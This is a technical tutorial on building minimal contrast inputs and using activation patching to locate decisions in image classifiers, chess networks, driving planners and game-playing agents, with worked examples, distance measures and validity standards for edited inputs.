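# Building Minimal Contrast Inputs to Locate Decisions in Vision, Game-Playing and Control Networks

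## What a contrast pair is and how it locates a decision

A contrast pair is two inputs to a neural network that differ in one controlled respect and lead the network to different decisions. For example, one input might be a photograph from the front camera of a car approaching a green traffic light, and the other a copy in which only the light has been changed to red. A network that plans the car's path drives on in the first case and stops in the second. Since only the light changed, it accounts for the change of plan. Contrast pairs are a basic tool of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Nobody wrote down the rules these networks follow. Training set their millions or billions of parameters, so researchers have to recover the rules by experiment.

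Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built this pair. Their planner takes an image from a single front camera, four seconds of the car's own past motion, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It generates fifty paths for the next five seconds, predicts an error for each, and picks the path with the lowest predicted error. They used an image-editing network to turn the green light red and left the past motion and route instruction unchanged. The chosen path went from forward motion to a full stop. Keeping the other two inputs fixed is important because planners can do well on standard driving benchmarks using only the car's past motion. If the red-light image had come with a history of braking, either could have caused the stop.

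The original image is the *base input* and the altered one is the *edited input*. Papers on language models usually call them "clean" and "corrupted", although the edited image here is an undamaged picture of a red light. Much of the literature calls the edited input a "counterfactual".

A contrast pair can show which feature of the input a decision depends on, as the traffic light does above, at least for that scene. It can also help find where the network carries that feature. A network computes in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are its *activations*. Gagvani and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the planner's activations into separate features. They compared these features on the two images and found that the red light strongly shifted a small set of them.

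That comparison only narrows the search, because changing the light changes many activations, including some that don't influence the path. Finding the ones that do requires intervening on them. Gagvani and colleagues did this by amplifying individual features. For edits that should make the car stop, amplifying a feature affected braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17.

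### Networks, decisions and how to measure them

What counts as a decision depends on the network. An *image classifier* takes the pixels of an image and scores each of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "truck"; its decision is the class with the top score. A *policy network* maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for every available action. Examples include the driving planner and the network inside a chess engine that takes a board position and assigns a probability to each legal move. A *generative model* produces realistic data, for instance by filling a hole in a photograph with plausible background. In this line of work, researchers mostly use it to make the edited input for studying another network.

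Recording only whether the decision flipped throws away too much, since most places inside a network contribute a part of the effect and few of them tip the balance alone. Researchers therefore choose a *decision measure*, a number that says how far the decision moved. A common one is the *log odds* of an action. If the network gives the action probability p, then

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 95% has log odds of about 3, and 27% has log odds of about −1. The *logit difference* is a related measure. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the difference between two answers' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When there are only two possible answers, the logit difference equals the log odds.

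Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a reason for not using the probability itself, based on how transformers, the architecture of most current language models and many vision networks, are built. The components of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, and the logits are roughly linear in that sum. A component that always adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. In the chess study by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, one intervention lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size takes a probability of 50% down to 13%, but it takes 99% down only to 94%, which would barely show on a chart of probabilities.

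The logit difference can also make damage to the network look like a partial return to the original decision. The network usually favours the other answer strongly on the edited input, so an intervention that only disrupts the computation and brings the logits of all answers closer together will reduce that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

Robot arms and cars produce movements, with no list of answers to compare. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) handles this geometrically. Let τ₀ be the path the arm would take on the original input ("pick up the apple"), τ_ref the path when the instruction names the other object in the same scene, and τ_patch the path after an intervention inside the network. The measure is

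E = ⟨τ_patch − τ₀, τ_ref − τ₀⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ₀‖²,

the share of the way from the original path to the other one that the intervention moved the arm. It is 0 for no movement in that direction and 1 for a complete switch. For a driving planner, the distance between the ends of two planned paths may be enough.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* is the standard way to intervene. It copies an internal value from the run on one input into the run on another and checks whether the decision moves. With the traffic-light pair it goes like this:

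1. Run the planner on the green-light image and store its activations.
2. Run it on the red-light image and note the decision measure.
3. Run it on the red-light image again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored value from the green-light run.
4. Let the later layers finish the computation from the altered value, and read off the decision measure.

Researchers then repeat the last two steps at other places in the network, often at every layer and position, to map where a copied value changes the outcome.

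The logic of contrast pairs comes from mediation analysis in medical statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so part of the drug's effect is direct and part comes through the aspirin. In a network, an activation corresponds to the aspirin because it lies between the input and the output. Networks are easier to experiment on than patients because the same network can run on both inputs repeatedly with everything else held fixed, whereas no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

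Some invented numbers show how to read a result. Suppose the log odds of driving on are 3 with the green light, −1 with the red light, and 1 on the red-light image after patching. The usual score, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out in this form, is

(patched − edited) / (base − edited) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Half of the light's effect passes through the patched place. The same calculation using probabilities (95%, 27% and 73%) gives about 68%, even though only the unit has changed and the network is the same.

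The score can exceed 1 if the copied value overshoots, or drop below 0 if it pushes the decision the wrong way. It becomes unstable when the base and edited inputs give nearly the same decision, because the denominator is then close to zero. A pair is therefore much more useful if it changes the decision by a large amount. The scores of different places don't have to add up to 1. A place late in the network may score 1 simply because it receives all the important information from earlier places.

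Patching also works in the other direction. The steps above copy activations from the base run into the edited run to try to restore the original decision, which patching papers call denoising. Noising copies activations from the edited run into the base run to try to destroy that decision. The activation copied in a successful denoising patch was sufficient, in that context, to bring the decision back, whereas the activation overwritten in a successful noising patch was necessary for keeping it.

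Restoring a component and destroying it can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Suppose components A and B both carry the information that the light is green, and the car drives on if *either* of them does. Restoring A alone makes the car drive on again, but destroying A alone changes nothing because B still works. An experimenter who ran only the destroying patch would conclude that A was irrelevant. If instead the car drives on only when *both* components carry the information, destroying either one stops the car, but restoring only one doesn't make it drive on. Real networks contain both arrangements, including backup components that take over when another fails, so it is worth running both patches.

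"Sufficient" and "necessary" always refer to a particular outcome. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, copies activations from the run on an edited image into the run on the original. If the answer changes, the edited activation is sufficient to reproduce the edit's effect, which is the same as saying that the original activation was necessary for the original answer.

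*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example of a positive result from a small image experiment. A network trained to count objects outputs 2 for an image with two objects and 1 for an image with one. Copying the activation at the second object's position from the two-object run into the one-object run raised the count from 1 to 2 in the early layers, but not in deeper ones. This kind of patching can mislead if it creates a mixture of activations that the network never produces on ordinary inputs.

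Patching traces only the *difference* between the two inputs, so the choice of edit determines what the experiment can find. For example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the paired sentence is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the places that handle the landmark, and if it is the Italian translation, patching finds the places that handle the language. With a green and a red light, patching can reveal what carries the colour, but a component that only registers a junction has the same value in both runs, so patching can't find it. In their work on chess, Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to choose which small change to make to the board, partly for this reason.

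The word "base" can be confusing here. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of patching, uses "base" for the input whose run receives the copied value and "source" for the input that supplies it. Either member of a contrast pair can be the base in this sense, depending on the direction of the patch.

### Why text makes it easy

Contrast pairs are usually easy to build for language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and swapping one word for another of the same kind usually leaves an ordinary sentence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) replaces "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The right answer changes from Paris to Rome, both answers are known in advance, and the remaining words are identical. If the two names have the same number of tokens,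 every position in one run has a counterpart in the other, so researchers know where to copy each activation.

Changing one word in an input can greatly change a model's output. Vig and colleagues gave a language model the opening "The nurse said that", and it assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. The ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1, an increase of about 4.6 in its natural log.

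Swapping one word for another can change more than intended. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes an occupation as well as changing the gender. Matching token counts is also a nuisance. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that one version of the Llama language model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", and that every model splits words differently. A few hours of careful work with a word list can solve both problems.

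Images have no unit that works like a word. Changing one pixel does not change what the image shows, and an object, with its shadow and reflections, covers thousands of pixels. Many vision networks are transformers that treat square patches of the image as tokens, but an object such as a zebra spans more than one patch. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses images with the whole object removed. A segmentation tool cuts out the object, and a generative model fills the hole with background.

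*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) edited both text and images, and its results show the extra labour that images require. After checking by hand, the team discarded fewer than 1% of its rewritten questions but about 10% of its edited images, because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the intended region. *SparseWAM* (2026) reports 400 image pairs of driving scenes for each type of edit. Two annotators inspected every edited image to confirm that the edit was complete, that the road, the other traffic and the viewpoint had not moved, and that the result looked like a photograph.

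Another option is to use two existing photographs instead of editing one. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. Both pictures are real, which is a clear advantage, but the grass differs between them. The team argues that vision networks tolerate small background differences. That may be true when a network names an animal, but it is a riskier assumption for a planner that has to judge distances.

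Even with a good image pair, the experimenter must still choose where to copy activations. In text-only models, patching a single token position is often enough. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that this failed in models that take both images and text, because the visual information spreads over many image tokens. Copying the activations at every position changed between 60% and 84% of the answers across nine models, while copying only those at the text positions changed at most 2%.

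A chess piece cannot be swapped as freely as a noun in a sentence. Removing one pawn may open a dozen lines of attack or leave a king in a check that could not occur in legal play. These side effects make a minimal pair harder to build, even though pieces and squares are discrete and the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied gives each square its own token.

In a sensor stream, each camera frame has to agree with the frames before it, with the car's measured speed or the robot arm's joint angles, and with the actions that led there. Changing one object may therefore mean changing everything recorded since it came into view. The robot-arm study *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* patched only at the first moment of each episode, when both objects were visible and the arm was in the same starting position in both runs. The paper reports that clean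 pairs could be built at no other point.

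## Minimal in what unit: pixels, objects, pieces or state variables

Turning a traffic light from green to red changes one object and, in a driving simulator, one variable. In the camera image, it changes perhaps a few hundred pixels out of a million. Switching from day to night also changes one variable in the simulator, but it changes every pixel. Whether an edit is minimal therefore depends on the unit, so researchers have to choose the unit before they search for the edit.

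The search usually has the following form. Let x be the base input, x̃ the edited input, and f a score that is positive for the original decision and negative for the other one. Then

minimize d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where d is a distance and M is the *data manifold*, the small region of all possible inputs where realistic data lie. The first condition says that the decision must change, and the second that the edited input must stay realistic. This is the version in Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, trace the problem to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, which asked only for a small distance and a changed decision. Later methods added a penalty for straying from the training data and another for the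 number of features changed. The last of these can conflict with the distance.

### How the distance changes the answer

Suppose a decision depends on two features through a linear score with weights 3 and 4. The base input scores 5, and the decision flips at 0. The smallest change in ordinary (Euclidean) distance runs straight against the weights:

−5 × (3, 4) / (3² + 4²) = (−0.6, −0.8).

Its length is 1, and it changes both features. If only one feature may change, the smallest edit is −5/4 = −1.25 on the second, since the first would have to change by −1.67. The one-feature edit is larger in Euclidean distance (1.25 against 1) but smaller by the sum of absolute changes (1.25 against 1.4). So the same score and input have two different minimal edits, and someone who saw only the one-feature edit might conclude that the first feature doesn't matter.

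The scale of each feature matters too. If the first feature is a distance in metres and someone records it in tens of metres, its weight rises from 3 to 30, and the smallest one-feature edit is now to that feature. This rarely causes trouble in images, because pixels all share one scale. A simulator's state mixes metres, speeds and angles, so somebody has to decide how many degrees count as equal to a metre. Counting the changed variables avoids that decision but treats small and large changes as equal. Counting pieces in chess has the same problem, since removing a pawn and removing a queen are both one-piece edits, so Jenner and colleagues looked for the edit that changed a weaker network's output least.

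Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, show the effect of the distance on real photographs. They used the family of distances

(Σ |xᵢ − x̃ᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives the sum of absolute changes and p = 2 the Euclidean distance. Compare changing one pixel by 1 with changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each. At p = 2 both edits have size 1. At p = 1 the spread-out edit is ten times as large, and at p = 1.5 about twice as large. Boreiko and colleagues fixed a budget for the distance and searched for the edit within it that made a chosen class most probable. With p = 1, single pixels took on unnatural, extreme colours. With p = 2 the changes spread over the whole image, background included, and with p = 1.5 they gathered on the object. Eighteen machine learning researchers judged 38% of the p = 1.5 images realistic, against 34%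 for p = 2 and 24% for p = 1. The classifier was the same throughout.

The strictly minimal edit also only just reaches the decision boundary, whereas activation patching works best when the two inputs' scores are far apart. In the linear example, requiring a score of −5 instead of 0 doubles both edits.

### Counting swapped regions

Another approach is to count edits in regions of an image. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, took a photograph of one bird species and asked how many regions from a photograph of another species they had to swap in before the classifier changed its answer. Their method works greedily:

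1. Run both photographs through the network up to its last convolutional layer. Each gives a 7 × 7 grid of cells, and each cell holds 512 numbers describing one part of the image.
2. Try replacing every cell of the first grid with every cell of the second. That makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. Run the rest of the network on each.
3. Keep the swap that most raises the log probability of the second species.
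4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the predicted class changes. The number of swaps is the size of the edit.

Checking every pair of swaps would take about 2.8 million runs, so the method tests one swap at a time. It can therefore miss a smaller set of swaps that works only in combination.

With the small networks of the time, changing the decision took an average of 2.67 swaps for handwritten digits and 1.46 for Sanskrit characters, both on a 4 × 4 grid. Birds took 7.4 swaps when the second species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar one. When Goyal and colleagues used a different photograph of the same second species, the best first cell to replace stayed the same in 78% of cases, compared with only 42% when they changed the species. So the part of the image that matters depends on the alternative decision, as you would expect if the classifier tells one pair of species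 apart by the beak and another by the wing.

The method makes its swaps inside the network, much as activation patching does. It never produces an edited photograph, and the composite pictures in the paper are only illustrations.

A search that only minimizes the number of swaps can put a head where a wing was. The swapped cells showed the same body part in only 20% of cases. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) added a penalty for mismatched parts, which raised the average number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8 and the share of matching parts, by its own measure, from 8% to 22%. Also letting the search draw on several photographs of the second species reduced the number of swaps to 3.9 and raised the share of matching parts to 35%. Two swap counts are therefore comparable only if both searches had the same swaps to choose from.

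### Fewer features or a smaller distance

Bender and colleagues argue against making the distance as small as possible. In their example, a photograph of a face lies on a classifier's boundary between "smiling" and "serious", and a faint change to scattered, unrelated pixels may be enough to change the label. They prefer an edit that is sparse in a space of meaningful features, such as one that plainly changes the mouth and leaves everything else alone, even if the distance is larger.

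To measure this, they used a second network that scores faces on 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "blond", and compared the scores before and after the edit. Sparsity is

1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change).

If the smile score moves by 2 and the other 39 scores move by 0.1 on average, the sparsity is 0.95.

The results support the argument only in part. On the smile task, the paper's method, which edits images through a generative model, scored 76% for sparsity, slightly below the 79% of an earlier method, ACE. It did much better than ACE, 73% against 29%, when the images had an added copyright tag that tended to appear with one of the two classes. But the two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sparsity.

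A more direct test used artificial images of a square on a plain background, which vary only in the square's brightness, its horizontal and vertical position, and the background's brightness. When Bender and colleagues switched off the part of their method that encourages sparse edits, every edit still flipped the classifier's decision, but sparsity fell from 95% to 62%. The classifier had wrongly learned to rely on the background. Retraining guided by the sparse edits removed 93% of its errors, compared with 69% for the less sparse edits.

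However, the part they switched off works on pixels, penalizing the sum of absolute changes and restoring the original pixels in some regions. Without it, the edits lose both their distance limit and their sparsity, so the experiment shows that restrained edits are better than unrestrained ones. It doesn't compare a large sparse edit with a small diffuse one, which is the comparison in the smile example.

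Some evidence suggests that people prefer the large sparse edit. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 students to alter misread digits so that a program would label them correctly. The half told to make the smallest possible changes made smaller ones than the other half, but still larger ones than algorithms designed to minimize distance. In a pilot, five people did the same with doodles. When the network had labelled a helicopter a mushroom, participants corrected it by drawing rotor blades, whereas the algorithms altered a few pixels almost invisibly.

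What a network uses can differ from what people find clear, though, and a list of meaningful features contains only what its makers thought of. Boreiko and colleagues searched in pixels and found that an image classifier associated watermarks with Granny Smith apples, because many of its training images of that class had one. Few people would have listed watermarks as a feature of apples. Pixel searches can turn up features that researchers hadn't suspected, but edits to objects or attributes are better for testing a specific suspicion.

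Pixel distance is a poor measure for mirror images. If a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, flipping it horizontally changes nearly every pixel but only one relation relevant to the question "Is the cup left or right of the plate?" Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used flipped photographs as pairs for questions of this kind. A search that minimized pixel distance would never propose such a flip. Counting relations is also problematic, because a flip reverses left and right for every pair of objects in the scene. With five objects side by side, ten relations change, and any writing comes out backwards. The flip counts as a one-relation edit only if the network's answer depends on just one of those relations.

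### When no single edit changes the decision

So far, one well-chosen change has always been enough. Now suppose that a car is approaching a red light and another car has stopped in front of it. The planner brakes if either is present:

| Traffic light | Car ahead | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| red | stopped | brakes |
| green | stopped | brakes |
| red | none | brakes |
| green | none | drives on |

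If we start from the first row, turning the light green on its own changes nothing, and neither does removing only the car. Single edits therefore miss both causes, just as destroying one of two redundant components changed nothing in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit.

A *joint edit* changes both features together. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses a definition of cause that can include several features. Roughly, a set of features is a cause if changing all of them changes the decision, possibly with some other features held fixed, and no smaller part of the set would do. Here the cause is the light and the stopped car together. The single edits are still necessary to rule out the possibility that changing the light alone would change the decision.

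As with patching, it helps to insert causes that are absent as well as remove causes that are present, as Mueller (2024) recommends in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. On the open road with a green light, adding either the red light or the stopped car makes the planner brake.

A graded measure of the decision may reveal an effect even when the decision itself doesn't change. Suppose the log odds of braking are −2, plus 4 for a red light and plus 4 for a stopped car. With both present they are 6, and removing either one lowers them to 2. The planner still brakes, with a probability of 88% instead of 99.8%, but the drop in log odds is large. If the planner instead adds 4 only once, whether one or both are present, removing either one leaves the log odds at 2, and single edits show no effect. Mueller expects that most overlapping causes inside networks add up, as in the first case, and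 wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the second kind in a large language model.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often an image contains separate regions that are each sufficient for the classifier's decision. The study divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when the other patches were hidden. The widest search found two or more such groups, with no patch in common, in about 18% of images, and narrower searches found them in 11% to 13%. The true share may be higher, since wider searches kept finding more.

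Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty objects in a scene allow 190 joint edits of two objects and more than a million edits of any size. For 49 patches, *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) gives an upper bound of 63 trillion minimal sufficient groups. A greedy search takes less computation, but when no single edit moves the score, it has no basis for choosing one. Shitole and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps up to fifteen promising combinations at each step and extends all of them.

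Researchers also cannot assume that changing more features pushes a decision further in the same direction. Kelly and Chockler took a photograph of a ladybug and found a small set of its pixels that a classifier still labelled "ladybug" without the rest. When they restored a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. The classifier labelled the complete photograph "ladybug" again.

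Searching for several *diverse edits* can find changes that a search for one minimal edit misses. On the open road, a search for one edit might turn the light red and end there, without revealing that a stopped car would also have made the planner brake. Bender and colleagues therefore search again while blocking the changes that earlier edits made. With a classifier for blond hair, this produced one edit that darkened the hair and another that made the face look more male or female, so the classifier was also relying on gender. But blocking earlier changes can't replace a joint edit. In the scene with both a red light and a stopped car, the only edit that works changes both, so the search finds nothing more once it blocks either change.

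## What makes an edited input valid

A chessboard with two white kings, a board that no game could produce and a board with six white knights are all strange, but for different reasons. The search for a minimal edit excludes strange inputs with a single condition, that the edited input must lie on the data manifold. In practice researchers have to say which kind of strangeness they want to exclude. An edited input is *valid* if it meets a stated standard. Four standards cover most cases, and each is normally stricter than the one before:

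- *Well formed*: the network can read it. An image, for example, has the right size and its pixel values lie in the right range.
- *Legal*: the rules of the domain allow it. These may be the rules of a game, the physics of a simulator or, for photographs, the laws of light and perspective.
- *Reachable*: some history leads to it from a starting state.
- *Typical*: the network met inputs like it in training.

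Papers on counterfactual explanations often use "valid" differently. Verma and colleagues call an edited input valid if the classifier gives it the desired label, even if the input looks odd.

The table below gives inputs that meet each standard but fail the next. Its last column uses Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of tracks and earns a reward the first time they cover each line segment. Contact with an enemy ends the episode. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used Amidar in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test how a trained agent copes with unfamiliar states.

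| Highest standard met | Image | Chess | Amidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| well formed | coloured static | two white kings | the player standing where there is no track |
| legal | the Eiffel Tower next to the Colosseum, with correct shadows | white pawns on a2, a3 and b2 | one segment already filled at the start |
| reachable | a zebra in a supermarket | six white knights | a state that human players reach but the agent never does |
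| typical | a zebra on grassland | a position from an ordinary game | a state from the agent's usual route |

White pawns on a2, b2 and a3 can't all be on the board in a legal chess game. Pawns never move backwards, so those on a2 and b2 must still be on their starting squares, but the pawn on a3 must have come from a2 or, by capturing, from b2. FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, calls a position illegal if no series of legal moves could have led to it. This definition merges two standards worth keeping apart, whether a position can be reached and whether the rules still work in it. Play can continue normally from the three-pawn position, but with two white kings it isn't clear what checkmate would mean.

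A state can also be reachable even if the trained agent never visits it. Witty and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the agent starts at a fixed square and moves one column to the right at every step, either straight, up or down. The squares on its learned route are *on-policy*, and the others it could have reached are *off-policy*. The upper left corner is unreachable because the agent can't climb that high within the first few columns, though an agent placed there could still reach the goal. Off-policy states aren't always atypical, since the agent may have visited them while exploring during training.

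Whether an edited input is reachable also depends on the starting point. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, discuss automated advice that tells someone to get a master's degree without getting any older. Plenty of people of that age have the degree, so the edited profile is typical, but this person can't reach it from their current situation. For a contrast pair, it is usually enough that the edited input is reachable from some ordinary start. It has to be reachable from the base input only if the network also sees the history that links the two.

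### Testing each standard

A few lines of code can check that an input is well formed, but checking legality requires a rule checker. The python-chess library has one that reports missing or extra kings, more than eight pawns on a side, pawns on the first or last rank, and impossible checks, among other faults. According to its documentation, a position can pass without being reachable. The three-pawn position is an example.

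The direct way to test whether an edited state is reachable is to begin at a start state and take permitted actions until the edited state appears. If the search fails, there may still be a route that nobody tried, so showing that a state is unreachable takes a proof. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) describes how much work this can be. Tromp drew two million random positions from a set that already satisfied many basic constraints. With help from other people and a specially adapted chess program, for each one he found either a game leading to it or a proof that none exists. Only 112,754 were reachable, under 6%. A one-piece edit to a position from a real game should be much more likely to give a reachable position, because the rest of the board came from legal play.

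With a simulator, generating reachable states is easier than checking afterwards whether a state is reachable. Witty and colleagues let the agent play for a while and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions. They also gave it control in the middle of games played by people or by other trained agents. All of these methods lead to states that the game can produce but that the agent might not have reached by itself.

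Typicality is the hardest standard to test because it requires a measure of distance from the data manifold. Verma and colleagues draw the manifold as a narrow band. The shortest path across the decision boundary leaves the band, while a longer, curved path stays inside it. Requiring typical inputs therefore often makes the minimal edit larger.

Gajcin and Dusparic list several ways to measure closeness to the manifold. One is the distance to the nearest training example, and another is how densely the data lie along a path from the base input to the edited one. A third uses a generative model trained on ordinary data. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large *reconstruction error* suggests that the input is unusual. Other generative models compute a *likelihood*, which should be low for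 unusual inputs. Both scores need a threshold set on ordinary data that the model hasn't seen, and both can mislead. For example, an autoencoder can easily rebuild a blank grey image even if no training image looked like it.

Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the field has no agreed definition of "realistic". They add that a game-playing agent has no ready-made training set to compare with, because it produces its own experience as it learns.

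An input can pass a statistical test and still fail the weaker standards. Moving one pawn to a3 changes only two of the 64 squares, so the position is still very close to real ones by most distance measures, even though no game can produce it. The rule checker is therefore worth running as well as the generative model.

Another test uses the network's activations. Witty and colleagues used the last layer of an agent's network to measure how far each altered Amidar state was from the training states. The agent played worst on states that were far from the training states. However, this test would miss failures that occur because the network treats two importantly different states as the same.

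Human inspection, which *SparseWAM* used for its edited driving scenes, is good at catching missing shadows and half-erased cars. It is less useful for judging whether an input was common in training. A person would see nothing wrong with an Amidar board that has one filled segment, but the agent never encountered that board at the start of a game.

### Three tests of the editor

So far the tests have looked at a single edited input. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, test the program that makes the edits. Let F(x, a, a\*) be the image an editor returns when it receives image x, the present value a of some attribute, and the requested value a\*. Let d be a distance and A a separate program that reads the attribute from an image. The three tests are:

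- *Composition*: d(x, F(x, a, a)) should be 0. Asking for a green light to be green should change nothing.
- *Reversibility*: d(x, F(F(x, a, a\*), a\*, a)) should be 0. Turning the light red and then green again should restore the original.
- *Effectiveness*: A(F(x, a, a\*)) should equal a\*. After the edit, the program should read the light as red.

Counterfactuals have these properties in every causal model, so an editor that fails one of them is not making true counterfactuals. However, even a perfect editor can't reverse an edit that destroys information. For example, once it has removed a pair of glasses from a face, the new image contains no record of which glasses to put back.

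Monteiro and colleagues tried the tests on coloured handwritten digits, where an edit could change the digit or its colour. An editor that always returned the original image had perfect scores for composition and reversibility, but when asked for a different digit it produced the right one only 10.5% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Another ignored the original image and drew a new digit with the requested properties. It produced the right digit 97% of the time, but its composition error was 19.0. A proper editor, which encoded the original and redrew it, got the digit right 98.7% of the time with a composition error of 6.0. But after ten null edits in a row, its error rose to 17.4, which means the output was almost as unrelated to the original image as a newly drawn digit.

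Improving an editor's result on one test can also worsen its result on another. On photographs of faces, keeping all 42 of an editor's internal variables fixed preserved the original well (a composition error of 3.7) but made edits to the smile less reliable, with a score of 0.85 out of 1. Keeping only eight fixed raised that score to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that the tests can't show which editor is best unless one editor does best on all three.

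Later papers have adapted the tests. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition on the grounds that the test is ill-defined for image generators that use guidance, a technique for making the requested attribute more pronounced. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, in which changing two attributes one after the other must give the same image as changing both at once. This would be useful for checking joint edits, such as turning a traffic light green and removing the car in front of it.

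An editor can pass all three tests and still have a side effect. For example, it might darken the road whenever it turns a light red and brighten it again whenever it turns the light green. A null edit would change nothing, a round trip would restore the original, and the light would have the requested colour. Detecting the side effect requires measuring the road's brightness separately, which someone has to think to do. An editor can easily learn this side effect if most of the red lights in its training data appeared at dusk.

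### When two features always vary together

The same problem affects the network under study. Verma and colleagues retell a well-known story, quite possibly apocryphal, about a military classifier that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well in testing and failed on the battlefield. The photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and those of enemy tanks from overcast days, so the classifier had learned the weather. Suppose someone had wanted to find this out beforehand with contrast pairs. They would have faced a dilemma:

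1. To tell whether the classifier uses the tank or the weather, they need pairs in which one changes and the other stays the same.
2. In the training photographs, the two always changed together.
3. So every such pair contains at least one photograph unlike anything in training.
4. A network's response to inputs unlike its training data may not show how it decides on ordinary ones.

The pairs that could answer the question are therefore atypical, and the typical pairs can't answer it.

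Suppose t is 1 for an enemy tank and 0 for a friendly one, and w is 1 for an overcast sky and 0 for sunshine. A classifier with the score 4t uses only the tank, one with the score 4w uses only the weather, and one with the score 2t + 2w uses both. If every enemy tank in the training photographs is under an overcast sky and every friendly one is in sunshine, all three classifiers give enemy tanks a score of 4 and friendly ones a score of 0. An enemy tank in sunshine distinguishes the classifiers, because they give it scores of 4, 0 and 2.

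Agents that learn by acting have the same problem, partly because their actions limit the states they encounter. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that an agent trained only on the states along its best routes is likely to pick up accidental correlations, for example between the background colour and the right move. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent could learn to rely on the position of either one.

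One response is to look for exceptions to the correlation, since few correlations are perfect. Monteiro and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small number can be enough, at least for training an editor. When digits and colours were independent, one of their editors could change the digit with an average colour error of 1.3 percentage points. When each digit had its own narrow range of colours, the error rose to 10.7. It fell to 2.3 when they gave 1% of the images a random colour and sampled the rare combinations more often in training. Without those randomly coloured images, the same resampling reduced the error only to 6.4, because the missing combinations had no images to sample.

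Exceptions, however, can differ from the usual inputs in more than one way. All the sunny photographs of enemy tanks might come from one desert campaign, so the sand would change along with the weather. Witty and colleagues warn of the same problem with off-policy states: a state taken from another player's game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once. A single exception shows only that something about that photograph mattered. If exceptions from several unrelated sources give the same result, they support a conclusion about how the network behaves on naturally occurring inputs. Retraining on more varied data produces a different network, so it doesn't solve the problem. In Amidar, an agent that began every training episode with 50 random actions scored nearly twice as much as the original in the altered games.

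An edit can also change the environment without making the task harder. The state is new to the agent, but added difficulty can't explain a failure. For example, filling one Amidar segment in advance leaves the player slightly closer to completing the level, yet Witty and colleagues found that it cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten. In many of the games with filled segments, the agent mostly stood still, and some episodes ended before it had covered a single segment.

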